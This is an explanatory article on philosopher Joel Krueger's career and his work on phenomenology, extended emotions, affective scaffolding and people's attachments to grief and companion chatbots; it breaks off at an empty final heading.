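# Joel Krueger: career, collaborators and work on mind, emotion and AI

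## Who is Joel Krueger, and how did he come to Exeter?

Joel Krueger is a philosopher at the University of Exeter in south-west England. He works in phenomenology, the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of cognitive science, mostly on emotions, how people understand one another, and mental illness. He also has long-standing secondary interests in music and Japanese philosophy. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists 121 publications. Readers outside philosophy are most likely to come across his name in discussions of artificial intelligence, because he has written with his Exeter colleagues Lucy Osler and Tom Roberts about the feelings people have for chatbots. That work builds on ideas he has been developing since he was a doctoral student.

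### Phenomenology, the four Es and Otto's notebook

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience from the point of view of the person having it. In *James, Nonduality, and the Dynamics of Pure Experience*, Krueger borrows an example from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. James noticed that people never hear thunder by itself. They hear it breaking in on a silence, and the contrast is part of how it sounds to them. An acoustician could measure how loud the thunder was, but a phenomenological description is about how people experience it. Such a description sets aside, for the time being, what caused the experience and whether the experience was accurate.

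Some phenomenologists, especially the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, wrote at length about the body as one moves and acts with it, rather than as an anatomist studies it. The Philosopher's *Artificial bodies and the promise of abstraction* credits phenomenology with this idea of the "lived body" and with a marked influence on 4E cognition, a newer family of views named for the words embodied, embedded, enacted and extended. The embodied view holds that thinking depends on the whole body as well as the brain, the embedded view that it relies on the surroundings, and the enacted view that it takes shape in what a creature does. The extended view goes furthest, holding that things outside the body can be parts of a mind. People who accept one of these views often reject another, and they disagree most sharply about the extended view. When someone multiplies two long numbers on paper,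 for example, they disagree about whether the paper only helps with the thinking or is also part of it.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers answered yes to questions like this in their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind". Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he takes everywhere. Otto hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks in the notebook, reads that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Inga, whose memory is good, hears of the same exhibition, remembers the street, and goes there too. Most of us would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her.

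Clark and Chalmers counted only some useful objects as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there without a second thought. A library book he consulted once would not qualify. Critics reply that the argument mistakes a cause of remembering for a part of the mind. They say the notebook helps Otto remember, much as a lamp helps people read, but that this doesn't show where his mind stops. These critics can still accept the embedded view. Krueger faces the same objection whenever he says that something outside the head is part of the mind and doesn't merely affect it.

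### From English literature to William James

According to his University of Exeter staff page, *Professor Joel Krueger*, Krueger took a BA in English at the University of California, Davis, and thought about becoming a poet until he realised he was terrible at it. He then took an MA in philosophy at San Francisco State University and a PhD at Purdue University in Indiana, which he finished in 2007. His adviser was Charlene Haddock Seigfried, a leading interpreter of William James. Krueger later wrote that he learned most of what he knows about James from her.

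The dissertation, *William James and Kitarō Nishida on "pure experience," consciousness, and moral psychology*, discusses James alongside Nishida, who founded the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy and drew on Zen Buddhism. Both men used the phrase "pure experience", and James's readers have never agreed on what he meant by it. James introduced it as the name of a "primal stuff" that makes up everything in the world. That sounds like a theory of what reality consists of, and Bertrand Russell engaged critically with it as he developed his own theory that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical.

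Krueger, following Seigfried, thinks James was mainly describing what experience is like when people are busy doing things. Someone who lunges for a wine bottle as it teeters off the table, for example, has no thought during the lunge of a self here and an object there. That division comes afterwards, when the person looks back and sorts the episode into parts. Krueger supports this reading with a passage near the end of the same essay, where James answers an imagined critic by saying that "there is no general stuff of which experience at large is made". The passage is good evidence that James did not want the single stuff taken literally, but his opening words do suggest a literal reading, and Krueger allows that commentators had reason to adopt it.

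In the dissertation, Krueger builds two arguments of his own on this foundation, one of which is about consciousness. He argues that if perceiving is something we do with our bodies, as James held, and this activity extends into the world, then the mind does too, "including the content of phenomenal consciousness", meaning what an experience is like for the person having it. He draws on several kinds of experiment, including work on change blindness, in which people fail to notice a large change to a scene when something masks the moment of change. A common interpretation is that we don't carry a detailed picture of the scene in our heads but look again when we need a detail, relying partly on the scene itself instead of an inner picture.

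This goes well beyond the case of Otto. His notebook holds something like a stored belief, but nobody supposes that his experience takes place on its pages. Clark himself argued in 2009 that the machinery of consciousness is probably still in the head. The experiments do not settle the matter either, because a creature might store little and look often while its experience depended only on its brain.

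The other argument is about morality. Krueger thinks Western philosophers have paid too much attention to reasoning that justifies an action in advance and too little to how people usually respond to a situation without reflecting. Drawing on Nishida and classical Buddhism, he describes being good as more like a bodily skill, learned through practice and used on the spot. This is a plausible account of how a kind person behaves most of the time, but it is less clear how it would deal with responses that are quick and well practised but wrong.

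The papers Krueger published in these years follow the same lines. In 2006 came *The Varieties of Pure Experience*, on James and Nishida, and "James on Experience and the Extended Mind", which, in the summary on PhilPeople, spreads the mind "out into the world of people and things". A 2008 article took up Nishida's account of the acting body. Another, the same year, dealt with Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who based ethics on our bodily exposure to other people, and a 2009 article set the American pragmatist John Dewey beside the *Daodejing*, the Chinese classic. (A Swiss bibliography, Philosophie.ch's *Joel W. Krueger*, adds an article on Nietzsche from 1978. It appeared almost thirty years before the doctorate and is not his.)

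Krueger's article on Levinas already shows his habit of pairing old philosophical texts with recent laboratory work. He argues that findings in developmental psychology and neuroscience support Levinas's picture of the self. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he also uses Levinas to explain why those findings matter ethically. That explanation is needed because even if experiments with infants show that people respond to one another very early in life, they cannot show that people owe one another anything.

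### Copenhagen and Durham

Krueger went from Purdue to the Center for Subjectivity Research at the University of Copenhagen, where he spent about five years as a research fellow. He was probably there by January 2008, because the center's *Annual report* for that year lists him among the postdoctoral staff without a starting date but includes one for colleagues who arrived during the year.

The philosopher Dan Zahavi, the psychiatrist Josef Parnas and the theologian Arne Grøn had founded the center in 2002 with money from the Danish National Research Foundation. It studies the self and its relations to other people and the world. Consciousness research was booming when they applied for the grant, but they preferred the older word "subjectivity". In the center's ten-year volume, they explain that philosophers had been writing about subjectivity since Descartes, and that a scientist who ignored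 them might miss something. They also wanted philosophers to talk to people who see patients or run experiments. In 2008 Parnas was studying disturbances in the sense of self in early schizophrenia, while Zahavi's topics included shame and the Buddhist doctrine that there is no self.

Among these colleagues, Krueger's interests shifted from one person's experience of a world, which had been the main subject of his dissertation, to how people make sense of each other. According to the 2008 report, he was investigating how movement, gesture and facial expression carry empathy between people. He was also interested in Moebius syndrome, a rare condition present from birth that leaves the face wholly or partly paralysed. The condition is a hard test for any theory that gives facial expression a large role in social life, because people who have it cannot smile or frown in the usual way. He kept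 up his work on Buddhist ideas of no-self and was starting on an account of music as something listeners actively explore. With two Copenhagen colleagues, Dorothée Legrand and Thor Grünbaum, he edited a special issue of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* on the experience of one's own body, which they introduced in *Dimensions of bodily subjectivity* (2009). He later helped to run the journal.

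The foundation's grant to the center ended in 2012. On 30 January 2013 Hearing the Voice, a research project at Durham University in north-east England, announced Krueger's arrival in *Welcoming Joel Krueger to the HtV team* (2013). The project drew on several disciplines to study the experience of hearing voices that no one else hears, which psychiatrists call auditory verbal hallucinations. Krueger was to find out what the experience is like, including whether the voices always sound like speech. Some people report "soundless voices", and others feel that the speaker is physically in the room. Other questions in the announcement were how hearers' surroundings and interpretations affect their relation to the voices, and whether better descriptions might help people cope.

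These questions matter for explaining what causes the voices. A leading psychological theory is that voice-hearers are hearing their own inner speech, the silent talk that goes on in most people's heads, and failing to recognise it. In "Stop, Look, Listen", a 2013 paper with an abstract on PhilPeople, Krueger and his co-authors object that researchers had been defining hallucinated voices by contrast with inner speech without first examining carefully what inner speech is like. The objection means that nobody could yet say how well the theory fits, though it does not refute it. A voice without any sound, or one that comes with a felt presence, seems hard for the theory to explain.

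At Durham, Krueger began working on a question with consequences for patients. Hearing the Voice reported that he hoped the work would be "applied phenomenology", useful in the clinic as well as in philosophy. His colleagues looked forward to three years of this work, but he left within a year.

### Exeter

Krueger has been at Exeter since autumn 2013 and is an associate professor, though the university's pages give him different titles. His staff page has "Professor Joel Krueger" at the top and "Associate Professor (Philosophy)" underneath. He is "Prof" in a members' list from Egenis, the university's Centre for the Study of Life Sciences, and "Dr" in the department's list, *Academic and research staff*, but both give his post as associate professor. Under the university's *Protocols for using the title Associate Professor*, associate professors may call themselves "Professor" in ordinary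 conversation, but they "are not full Professors of the University".

Egenis includes life scientists, philosophers, historians, sociologists and anthropologists. Krueger belongs to a group within it that studies the mind in relation to the body and to culture. According to the University of Exeter's *Mind, Body and Culture*, the group treats the mind as more than a set of problem-solving abilities and gives equal attention to what people feel and to what they absorb from the society around them. Giovanna Colombetti, a philosopher of emotion who also works in the 4E tradition, leads the group with Rebecca Lynch. Osler and Roberts are also members of Egenis. Osler followed a similar path to Krueger's, earning a master's degree from Copenhagen before her doctorate at Exeter.

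He is also an associate editor of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, which publishes philosophical and scientific work on consciousness and thought. Zahavi and the American philosopher Shaun Gallagher edited the journal for more than two decades. Krueger stayed on when Maxime Doyon and Anthony Vincent Fernandez took over in June 2025, as Daily Nous reported in *New Editorial Team at Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*.

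SWDTP's *Joel Krueger*, written for prospective doctoral students in the region, lists his method as "Non-empirical/theoretical", which is accurate for most of his writing. He has co-authored a few experimental papers on Moebius syndrome, but otherwise he takes his evidence from other people's experiments and from what patients, musicians and parents report about their own lives.

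## What does Krueger argue about emotions and other minds?

Since his years in Copenhagen, Krueger has argued against what he calls the "unobservability principle", the assumption that nobody can observe another person's mind. When a friend comes home with slumped shoulders and answers in a flat voice, we would usually say we can see that she is sad. Many psychologists and philosophers accept the principle and would say that we see only her posture and hear only her tone of voice, and have to infer her sadness from these. Krueger's argument against the principle led him to ask how much of an emotion lies outside the head, and whether some of it might lie outside the body too.

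### Seeing that someone is sad

For several decades, researchers had two main theories of how we work out what other people feel. According to "theory theory", we apply a rough theory of how minds work, a little as a scientist would. According to simulation theory, we imagine being the other person and notice what we would feel. Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, drawing on Max Scheler and other early phenomenologists, replied that we often need neither, because we perceive the emotion in the person's behaviour. This view is called direct social perception.

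Krueger agreed with them but thought they had been vague about what it means for behaviour to "express" an emotion. In *Seeing mind in action* (2011), he considers the philosopher Joel Smith's suggestion that another person's misery is like the back of an object. We experience a whole tomato even though we see only its front, and Smith thought we similarly experience a person's misery when we see only a frown. Krueger points out that we can walk round a tomato to check, but walking round a friend will never bring her misery into view, so Smith's account still leaves her mind hidden.

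Krueger argues that some emotions consist of several things working together, including brain activity, changes in the rest of the body, a feeling and an outward expression. On this view, a frown is part of a person's misery, so when we see the frown, we see part of the emotion.

Krueger's argument that we can see misery in a frown, and not just the frown itself, depends on the frown being part of the misery. His main evidence comes from people who can't make the expression. A man with Moebius syndrome, the facial paralysis that Krueger had studied in Copenhagen, said "I sort of think happy or I think sad", and thought his feelings were probably weaker than other people's. A woman with the condition said she had no emotions as a child and acquired them in Spain, where she learned to express herself with her whole body. Neither had ever had a mobile face for comparison, so in *Direct Social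 Perception* (2018), a handbook chapter, Krueger adds the case of a man with Bell's palsy, which paralyses the face later in life. The man described an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as his face recovered. People who have had Botox injections also report less intense emotions, as do some people with severe spinal cord injuries.

Krueger thinks some thoughts and intentions have visible parts as well. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues asked children and adults to explain how they had solved a maths problem while keeping a list of words or letters in mind. The participants remembered more of the list when they could gesture, which suggests that gesturing did some of the mental work. In another experiment, people watched actors lift a box, seeing only patches of light on the actors' bodies. They could judge how heavy the box was and tell when an actor was only pretending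 it was heavy. This shows that people can learn a lot from movement, but the movement might be only a very good clue to the intention rather than part of it.

The findings about paralysis are open to the same doubt. The face may send signals to the brain, which then produces a stronger feeling. In that case a frown helps to cause misery and gives other people evidence of it, but the misery stays hidden. Critics raise the same objection about Otto's notebook. Two of them, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, point out that the spinning of a bowling ball doesn't extend into the pins it knocks down. Krueger answers that the ball acts on the pins in one direction, while a feeling and its expression keep altering each other. Adams and Aizawa also give the example of an air conditioner, whose parts do affect each other, although only the coil cools the air. Krueger replies that the coil won't cool anything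 if the fan breaks.

That is true, but it shows only that the coil needs the fan. The coil also needs a power station, which few people would call part of the air conditioner. Krueger has a better point when he says that an expression, unlike someone's hair, does a job of its own in the emotion. Whether this makes the expression part of the emotion depends on what we mean by an emotion. In *Extended Emotions* (2016), Krueger and Thomas Szanto describe an influential model by the psychologist Klaus Scherer in which an emotion has five components, one of which is its expression in the face and voice. Anyone who accepts this model has granted Krueger's premise, but someone who thinks that anger is just the feeling of being angry will reject that premise. Reports from people with paralysed faces can't settle the matter, because both sides can explain why the feeling would weaken.

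Pierre Jacob objected that Krueger's view amounts to behaviourism, on which anger is nothing more than scowling and clenched fists. Krueger answers that an expression is only part of an emotion, as the tip of an iceberg is only part of the iceberg. He gives a similar answer to Aizawa, who pointed out that people with locked-in syndrome remain conscious although they can move little except their eyes. On Krueger's view, the other parts of an emotion can continue without its expression. This meets the objection but makes the view hard to test, because Krueger can say that part of the emotion has gone if a paralysed person's feelings fade, and that the inner parts have survived if they don't.

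William McNeill had a different worry, that someone who has seen part of an emotion may not have seen the emotion, just as someone who has seen a few trees may not have seen the wood. Krueger, following his former Copenhagen colleague Søren Overgaard, replies that it depends on the part. A visitor who has seen the main buildings of the University of Exeter has seen the university, but one who has seen only a pebble from outside Krueger's office has not. This seems right, and it means that direct perception will work better for some emotions than for others. Rage usually shows, but jealousy often doesn't, and Krueger accepts that we may need inference or imagination to detect it.

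### Babies, mothers and music

Someone could accept everything Krueger says about faces and still hold that emotions don't extend beyond the body, since a frown is part of the frowning person's body. In *Varieties of extended emotions* (2014), he counts an emotion as genuinely extended only if it reaches into the person's surroundings. He had already argued in 2013 that this happens between babies and their caregivers.

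Young babies can't soothe themselves well or direct their own attention, so adults do much of this for them. For instance, a mother jiggles her baby during a feed to keep it interested, and the baby's response affects what she does next. Krueger concludes that the regulation of the baby's feelings takes place in the pair, not in the baby alone.

In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind* (2014), Giovanna Colombetti and Krueger review several relevant experiments. When a mother keeps her face still and stops responding, her baby becomes distressed and tries to soothe itself. Babies also withdraw when they see their mothers over a delayed video link, where the mothers' smiles are out of time with their own. Babies whose mothers have depression respond less to faces in general, and a still face upsets them less, perhaps because they no longer expect much response.

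The video experiment is the most useful to Krueger because it suggests that babies need a response to what they have just done, not merely a friendly face. It is good evidence that mother and baby continually affect each other, but tennis players also do this during a rally, and we don't say that they share a mind. The mother might be part of the baby's calm, or she might just be a very reliable cause of it.

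Music is a harder case, because a recording doesn't respond to anyone. In "Doing things with music" (2011), Krueger described music as a kind of technology that people use for their own purposes. He went further in "Affordances and the musically extended mind" (2014). An affordance is a possibility for action or feeling that a thing offers someone, and music offers listeners a pattern to synchronize with. Krueger argues that when they do, the music takes over some of the regulation of their emotions and lets them have more complex feelings than they could have without it. He concludes that the music is part of the physical basis of those emotions. One of his examples is a woman who told the sociologist Tia DeNora that, after losing a baby, she grieved by shutting herself in a room with Verdi's *Requiem*.

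Luke Kersten, then at Carleton University in Ottawa, also believed that music extends the mind, but for a different reason. Kersten (2014), in *Music and Cognitive Extension*, starts from the claim that thinking and perceiving are kinds of computation and that a computation can include things outside the head. He argues that listeners detect patterns of pitch and timing already in the sound, so the sound is part of the system that perceives music. His evidence is an experiment in which people heard 38 artificial melodies and found them more musical when the pitches and timings came from a small set of values with fixed relations between them. Krueger was surprised that Kersten left out emotion, since people listen to music largely for how it makes them feel.

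Kersten thought that Krueger had not shown how a listener and a piece of music become a single system. Both used a test from the philosopher Robert Wilson. A person and an object pass it if they are reliably connected, if each affects the other, and if together they can do something that neither could do alone. The second condition was the difficult one for Krueger, because we don't seem to change a song by listening to it the way Otto changes his notebook by writing in it.

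Krueger replies in *Musical Manipulations and the Emotionally Extended Mind* (2014) that listeners change music all the time. A DJ watches the dance floor and adapts the set to the crowd. People at home turn up the bass, repeat a chorus they love or reorder songs, and how this makes them feel affects what they do next. Even those who leave the controls alone can choose which parts of the music to follow.

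Turning up the bass is the best of these examples because it changes the sound itself. Choosing what to follow changes the listener's experience but not the recording, and the DJ who responds to the crowd is a person, not the music. The bass example gives Krueger an answer to Kersten about two-way influence. But people also adjust a shower until the water feels right, and nobody thinks the boiler is part of their comfort, so Krueger still has to show that two-way influence is enough to make the music part of the emotion.

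Krueger also argues that music gives us access to emotions we could not otherwise have. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the music is part of those emotions. Climbers can't feel the elation of reaching a summit without a mountain, and the mountain isn't part of their elation.

Krueger and Szanto make their own distinction between objects that merely affect us and objects that become part of what we feel. They imagine Inga lighting candles to relax after work. The candles are not part of her calm, they say, because they affect her but she doesn't affect them. A musician's playing and feelings, by contrast, change each other. The contrast is helpful, but it does little to show that music becomes part of what an ordinary listener feels. Skipping to another song seems closer to lighting another candle than to playing the violin. Krueger has a stronger case for the violinist than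 for the listener, though even that case is open to Adams and Aizawa's objection.

Szanto was at the University of Copenhagen when the survey appeared in *Philosophy Compass* in December 2016. He had been writing about emotions that people share, and the survey discusses these at length. One example comes from Scheler, who described a father and mother standing beside the body of their dead child. Each sees and hears the other's grief, which changes their own, and they experience it as "our" grief. Krueger and Szanto distinguish this from panic in a crowd, where people can catch a feeling from one another without being aware that they share it. They also admit that defenders of extended emotions have not yet said clearly enough which kinds of emotion extend, or which parts of them.

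### What a handbag does

In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger study many of the same examples without settling the dispute about extension. Colombetti had argued elsewhere, with Tom Roberts, that emotions can extend into the world, so she and Krueger were both already sympathetic to the stronger view. In this paper they deliberately defend a weaker one.

Affective scaffolding is the use of objects, places and other people to shape, sustain or regulate how one feels. Colombetti and Krueger adapted the idea from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Beavers build dams that change their habitat, and the changed habitat then affects how they and their offspring behave. Sterelny thought that people do something similar when they make tools for thinking, such as calendars and written language. Colombetti and Krueger point out that people also arrange their surroundings to influence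 how they feel.

They compare scaffolds along three dimensions, which they also take from Sterelny. The first is trust, which can mean believing what we read on a map or expecting a song to cheer us up. The second is entrenchment, which is how far a person and a thing have adapted to each other through use. The third is whether the scaffold serves one person or a group.

A handbag is an everyday example. The French sociologist Jean-Claude Kaufmann found that, besides keys and a phone, women carried lucky charms, old theatre tickets, notes from people they loved and sometimes a small weapon. A woman who touches a charm before an interview trusts it to steady her, whether or not she believes in luck. Her bag is also deeply entrenched, since she has filled it over the years with things that matter to nobody else. One woman told Kaufmann that going out without her bag felt like an amputation.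 Others chose a bag for how it looked on them, so it became part of how they pictured their own bodies.

Unlike a handbag, which usually serves only its owner, a church serves a whole congregation. In the 1960s, Catholic priests who had celebrated the Eucharist with their backs to the people began to face them across the altar. Colombetti and Krueger link this and other changes in church layout to a wish for a closer relationship with the priest and with God. People who grew up with the new layout came to expect that closeness.

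These claims are weaker than the claim that the mind extends into objects, because they leave open whether the handbag is part of the woman's mind. People who think it is and people who think it only helps her stay calm can both accept everything Colombetti and Krueger say about it. Sterelny treats the extended mind as a special case, in which a single person uses something highly trusted and deeply entrenched. Colombetti and Krueger doubt that the two camps will ever agree, because the camps start from different intuitions about what a mind is. Given how the argument over music went, the weaker position seems a sensible one to fall back on.

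Almost anything can be a scaffold, from a holiday to a cup of tea, so calling something a scaffold doesn't explain much until we know how it affects people and whose purposes it serves. A gambling machine also regulates feelings, but for the casino's benefit. Jussi Saarinen's *What can the concept of affective scaffolding do for us?* (2020) is a constructive critique of the idea. Colombetti's *Emoting the Situated Mind* (2020) classifies the material things that people use as scaffolds.

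### Illness, disability and other people's spaces

If people depend on their surroundings to keep their feelings steady, it should matter a good deal when those surroundings stop helping. Krueger (2018) applied this idea to phenomenological psychopathology, which studies what mental illness is like for the people who have it. In *Affective affordances and psychopathology*, Krueger and Colombetti argue that researchers in this field had said little about the material environment of people with depression or schizophrenia. They think we need reliable things and places to regulate our feelings from day to day. A patient who goes into hospital, for example, may lose most of these at once. It is harder to tell cause from effect, since losing familiar surroundings might make an illness worse, but an illness might also stop familiar surroundings from having their usual effect.

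Krueger has also helped test whether gestures can make up for missing facial expression. In a 2015 study, he and his colleagues trained five teenagers with Moebius syndrome to use more gestures. Observers rated the rapport in their conversations more highly after the training, but self-reported rapport did not change significantly. With only five teenagers, the study can't support a firm conclusion and could easily have missed a real improvement. It also can't show whether a gesture is part of an emotion, because it measured rapport and not how strongly the teenagers felt things.

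The teenagers were expected to do most of the adapting in the training, but in his work on autism Krueger asks other people to adapt more. Psychologists have often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a problem with understanding other minds. Krueger argued in 2021 that some of these difficulties come instead from spaces that other people have built to suit themselves. In an office with bright lights and constant chatter, where everyone expects eye contact, an autistic employee may find it hard to think and may strike colleagues as unfriendly. The same person might get on well with them in a quiet room where nobody minds if he looks away.

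This fits with Krueger's view of the mind. In an article that connects direct social perception with the enacted view, he describes thinking as made up of processes "looping through brain, body, and world". If he is right, a social difficulty need not start in one person's brain. Krueger also says that seeing what others feel is partly a skill. People who have practised mostly on non-autistic faces and gestures may therefore be bad at seeing what an autistic person feels, and the failure to understand would be partly theirs.

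Krueger's claim covers only some of the difficulties, and a quieter office would not remove them all. An autistic person may find conversation tiring even among friends in a familiar place. Researchers could find out how much the surroundings contribute by changing a room and asking both autistic and non-autistic people who use it whether they find it easier to talk there.

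## What happens when people grieve with, befriend or love a chatbot?

Unlike the songs, handbags and churches in Krueger's earlier work, chatbots can hold a conversation. Some people who talk to one every day come to treat it as a friend, a lover or someone they have lost. Krueger has written about these attachments with two other Exeter philosophers, Lucy Osler and Tom Roberts.

Osler came to philosophy from law. Her CV lists the Legal Practice Course, which trains solicitors, in 2010–2011, several years before her master's degree in Copenhagen. She studies how people encounter one another online, as well as addiction, eating disorders and envy. She was at Cardiff University when she and Krueger wrote about grief, and later returned to Exeter as a lecturer.

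Roberts is a senior lecturer whose Exeter profile, *Dr Tom Roberts*, lists embodied and extended cognition among his interests. He has written several papers about absence, including what it is like when a feeling is missing. In 2021 he and Krueger wrote about loneliness as an experience of absence, and PhilPeople lists both among the editors of a 2026 book on loneliness.

### Emotions online

In "Engineering Affect" (2019), Krueger and Osler applied the idea of affective scaffolding to the internet. They argued that people now regulate their feelings in "technosocial niches", shared environments that are partly online and partly offline and have their own technologies and norms. In a group chat among old school friends, for example, someone who has had a bad day can complain from the bus, and everyone knows how much complaining is acceptable and what kind of joke will help. Krueger and Osler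 emphasised that the internet, unlike a scaffold such as a handbag, is full of other people and that nobody controls all of it, so someone who posts in search of sympathy may get ridicule instead.

Their "Taking Watsuji online" (2022) draws on the Japanese philosopher Tetsurō Watsuji, who thought our experience of the world is social from the start. The paper connects the rhythm, style and tone of someone's messages with the feeling that the person is present. This matters for bereavement because a chatbot can keep producing messages in a person's style after they die.

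### Talking to the dead

In *Communing with the Dead Online*, Krueger and Osler (2022) argue that chatbots modelled on people who have died can help some people grieve. They draw on the case of Eugenia Kuyda, a tech entrepreneur whose friend Roman Mazurenko died suddenly in November 2015. To keep speaking to him, she built a chatbot using more than 30 million lines of Russian text and thousands of messages that the two had exchanged.

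Krueger and Osler describe grief as a response to losing someone who matters to us, and as something we do as well as feel. A woman whose husband dies also loses the habits she shared with him. She may look for him in his chair when she comes home, or no longer see much point in planning a holiday. C. S. Lewis wrote after his wife's death that his own body was "like an empty house". The poet Denise Riley felt that time had stopped when her son died, although she knew it continued for everyone else. Krueger and Osler think she found some solace in this feeling because it kept her close to him.

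According to an older view, often attributed to Freud, bereaved people should detach themselves from the dead so they can form new attachments. In 1996, Dennis Klass and two colleagues set out the "continuing bonds" view, according to which people can instead develop a new relationship with the person who has died. Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot might help with this by restoring some "habits of intimacy", the ways in which people who trust each other make sense of the world together. The habits they discuss include conversation, help with managing emotions, and a sense of sharing time. For example, talking to a partner about our day may leave us less annoyed about a colleague's rude remark.

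People who used Roman's chatbot described all of these. One friend asked it for advice and felt he was getting to know Roman better. Another used it to vent about work. Roman's mother said that reading his thoughts on different subjects gave her "the illusion that he's here now". A chatbot can answer, unlike a grave or a photograph, and people can turn to it whenever they feel low, which most can't do with a grave.

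Most of this evidence comes from what people close to one man told one journalist in 2016. Some of his friends had serious reservations about the chatbot. The reports show that it comforted people, but they can't show whether it helped them adjust over the following years. Krueger and Osler claim only that chatbots may be useful for some people.

Adam Buben and Patrick Stokes fear that people will use chatbots to replace the dead instead of remembering them. Stokes argues that this wrongs the dead by using them to make ourselves feel better. He also thinks it degrades them as they were in life, because it implies that anything able to play their part would have done just as well. He compares it to buying a new pet of the same breed and giving it the old one's name. Building on work by Shelly Kagan and Michael Cholbi, Krueger and Osler add the worry that if grieving helps people learn who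 they are without the person they lost, those who avoid grief miss that chance.

Krueger and Osler agree that replacing the dead would be wrong, but they doubt that most people will try. They point out that a chatbot offers only "thin reciprocity". We can tell it about our day, but it has had no day of its own to tell us about, and they think we feel this lack as we talk to it. They also think users engage in make-believe. Kuyda knows that Roman is dead and imagines for a while that she is talking to him, much as people have always held imaginary conversations with the dead. According to Kuyda, people used many of their messages to the chatbot to tell Roman things they had never had time to tell him, so they needed a listener more than a perfect copy of him.

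This describes Kuyda well, but Stokes worried less about people like her than about what later users might slip into. The shallowness of the conversation is a weak safeguard against that, because companies have good reason to make their chatbots more convincing. Krueger and Osler mostly set commercial motives aside, though they warn at the end that companies have "an incentive to sustain grief" if they earn more when people keep talking.

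Regina Fabry and Mark Alfano wrote about these chatbots in 2024, calling them "deathbots". Krueger and Osler had avoided that name because, as gamers, they thought it sounded like a killing machine. Fabry and Alfano treat deathbots as affective scaffolds, which is close to Krueger and Osler's approach, but they give more attention to the possible harms. This emphasis is useful because a chatbot might do harm without replacing the dead person. A widow could know that her husband is dead and still lose sleep or stop seeing her friends because she talks to his chatbot every night.

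### Real feelings for an imaginary friend

In *Real feeling and fictional time in human-AI interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) extend the idea of make-believe to chatbots in general. They want to explain why people confide in a chatbot, laugh at its jokes and miss it when it changes, even though they know it is software with no feelings. They argue that these users are taking part in a fiction, but that their feelings are real, as they are when someone cries over a character in a film.

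Few users tell themselves to start pretending. Krueger and Roberts think people pretend mostly through what they do, such as saying "you're welcome" to a supermarket checkout or taking a chatbot's advice to heart. This fits Krueger's view that much of our mental life consists of bodily activity. The pretence is also hard to detect, because someone who sincerely believed in the chatbot would do the same things.

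Fintan Mallory had reached a similar view in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) by thinking about language. Widely accepted theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's sentences are meaningless, because the system that produces them doesn't intend to communicate anything. Mallory suggests that we treat them as meaningful within a game of make-believe.

Krueger and Roberts propose that people become more attached to a chatbot the more they imagine it having a life of its own between conversations. We do something similar with fictional characters. A film shows only parts of a character's life, and we fill in the rest. We assume that Mary Poppins goes on existing between scenes, and fans of a sitcom may wonder what the characters are doing this week. People don't imagine a supermarket checkout having a life like this. It is easier to imagine one for a chatbot that remembers yesterday's conversation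 and says something new about it.

Chatbots also resemble video games, because both respond to their users. A player who betrays a character in *Cyberpunk 2077* will find that the character behaves differently later, whereas a reader can't change what happens to Heathcliff. A chatbot that adapts to its user similarly reflects their history together. The musician Holly Herndon had this experience with Spawn, a neural network that she and her partner Mat Dryhurst trained on her own and other people's voices for her 2019 album *Proto*. She called Spawn "an ensemble member" but also said "there's no consciousness yet". Krueger and Roberts think treating Spawn as a performer lets Herndon respond to its surprises as she would to another musician's. She is an unusually clear case, since she helped build the system and had artistic reasons to play along.

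Krueger and Roberts give examples to support their claim about time but no measurements. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same chatbot, telling only one group what the chatbot had been "doing" since the last conversation, and comparing how attached each group became.

If the claim is true, it weakens Krueger and Osler's answer to Stokes. They had said that bereaved people would notice that a chatbot has no world of its own, and that this would stop them from replacing the dead with it. Two years later, Krueger and Roberts expected chatbots to learn new skills and work with other chatbots while their users were away, and expected users to imagine richer lives for them as a result. If they are right, a chatbot's lack of a world will become harder to notice as the technology improves.

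### The Replika users

Replika, a companion chatbot that Kuyda developed after the Roman chatbot, provides a test of the theory with people who did not help build the software. In 2023 the company disabled sexual role play after a ruling about children's possible exposure to it. Many paying users found that their affectionate companion had turned cold overnight, and one wrote that it was like being in love with someone who "got a damn lobotomy".

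Krueger and Roberts say this shows how deeply people had built Replika into their daily lives. That is plausible, but people can rely on a chatbot in this way without make-believe. Someone who relies on a conversation every night to calm down loses something real when it stops, whatever she believed about the chatbot. Affective scaffolding explains her distress well enough, whether or not she was pretending.

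Another user, a married man, said that his relationship with his Replika, Lily Rose, was as real as his marriage. Even after the company let existing users return to the earlier version, he worried that she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers". Krueger and Roberts could answer that he was speaking from inside the fiction, like a fan who worries about a sitcom character. But if they treat every sincere-sounding remark as part of the fiction, nothing a user says could count against their view. A more revealing question would be whether users would pay to save a chatbot from deletion if they could never talk to it again.

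Some people do believe that a chatbot is conscious. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe this about the company's language model LaMDA, went public with his concerns and lost his job. Krueger and Roberts think he was mistaken, and suggest that sincere belief would change how people interact with chatbots and might make the chatbots less effective.

Beliefs of this kind may be common. *The Language Trap* cites a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. People can believe this without thinking that ChatGPT cares about them, so the finding doesn't refute Krueger and Roberts, but it makes it riskier to assume that users know they aren't talking to a conscious being.

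Some evidence also counts against the suggestion that belief gets in the way. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who saw chatbots as conscious or otherwise humanlike often reported better social health and less loneliness. The cause might run the other way, since people who benefit a lot from a chatbot may be more willing to credit it with a mind. Make-believe seems a good account of some users and a doubtful one of others, and nobody yet knows how large each group is.

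### Does it help to know that it's pretend?

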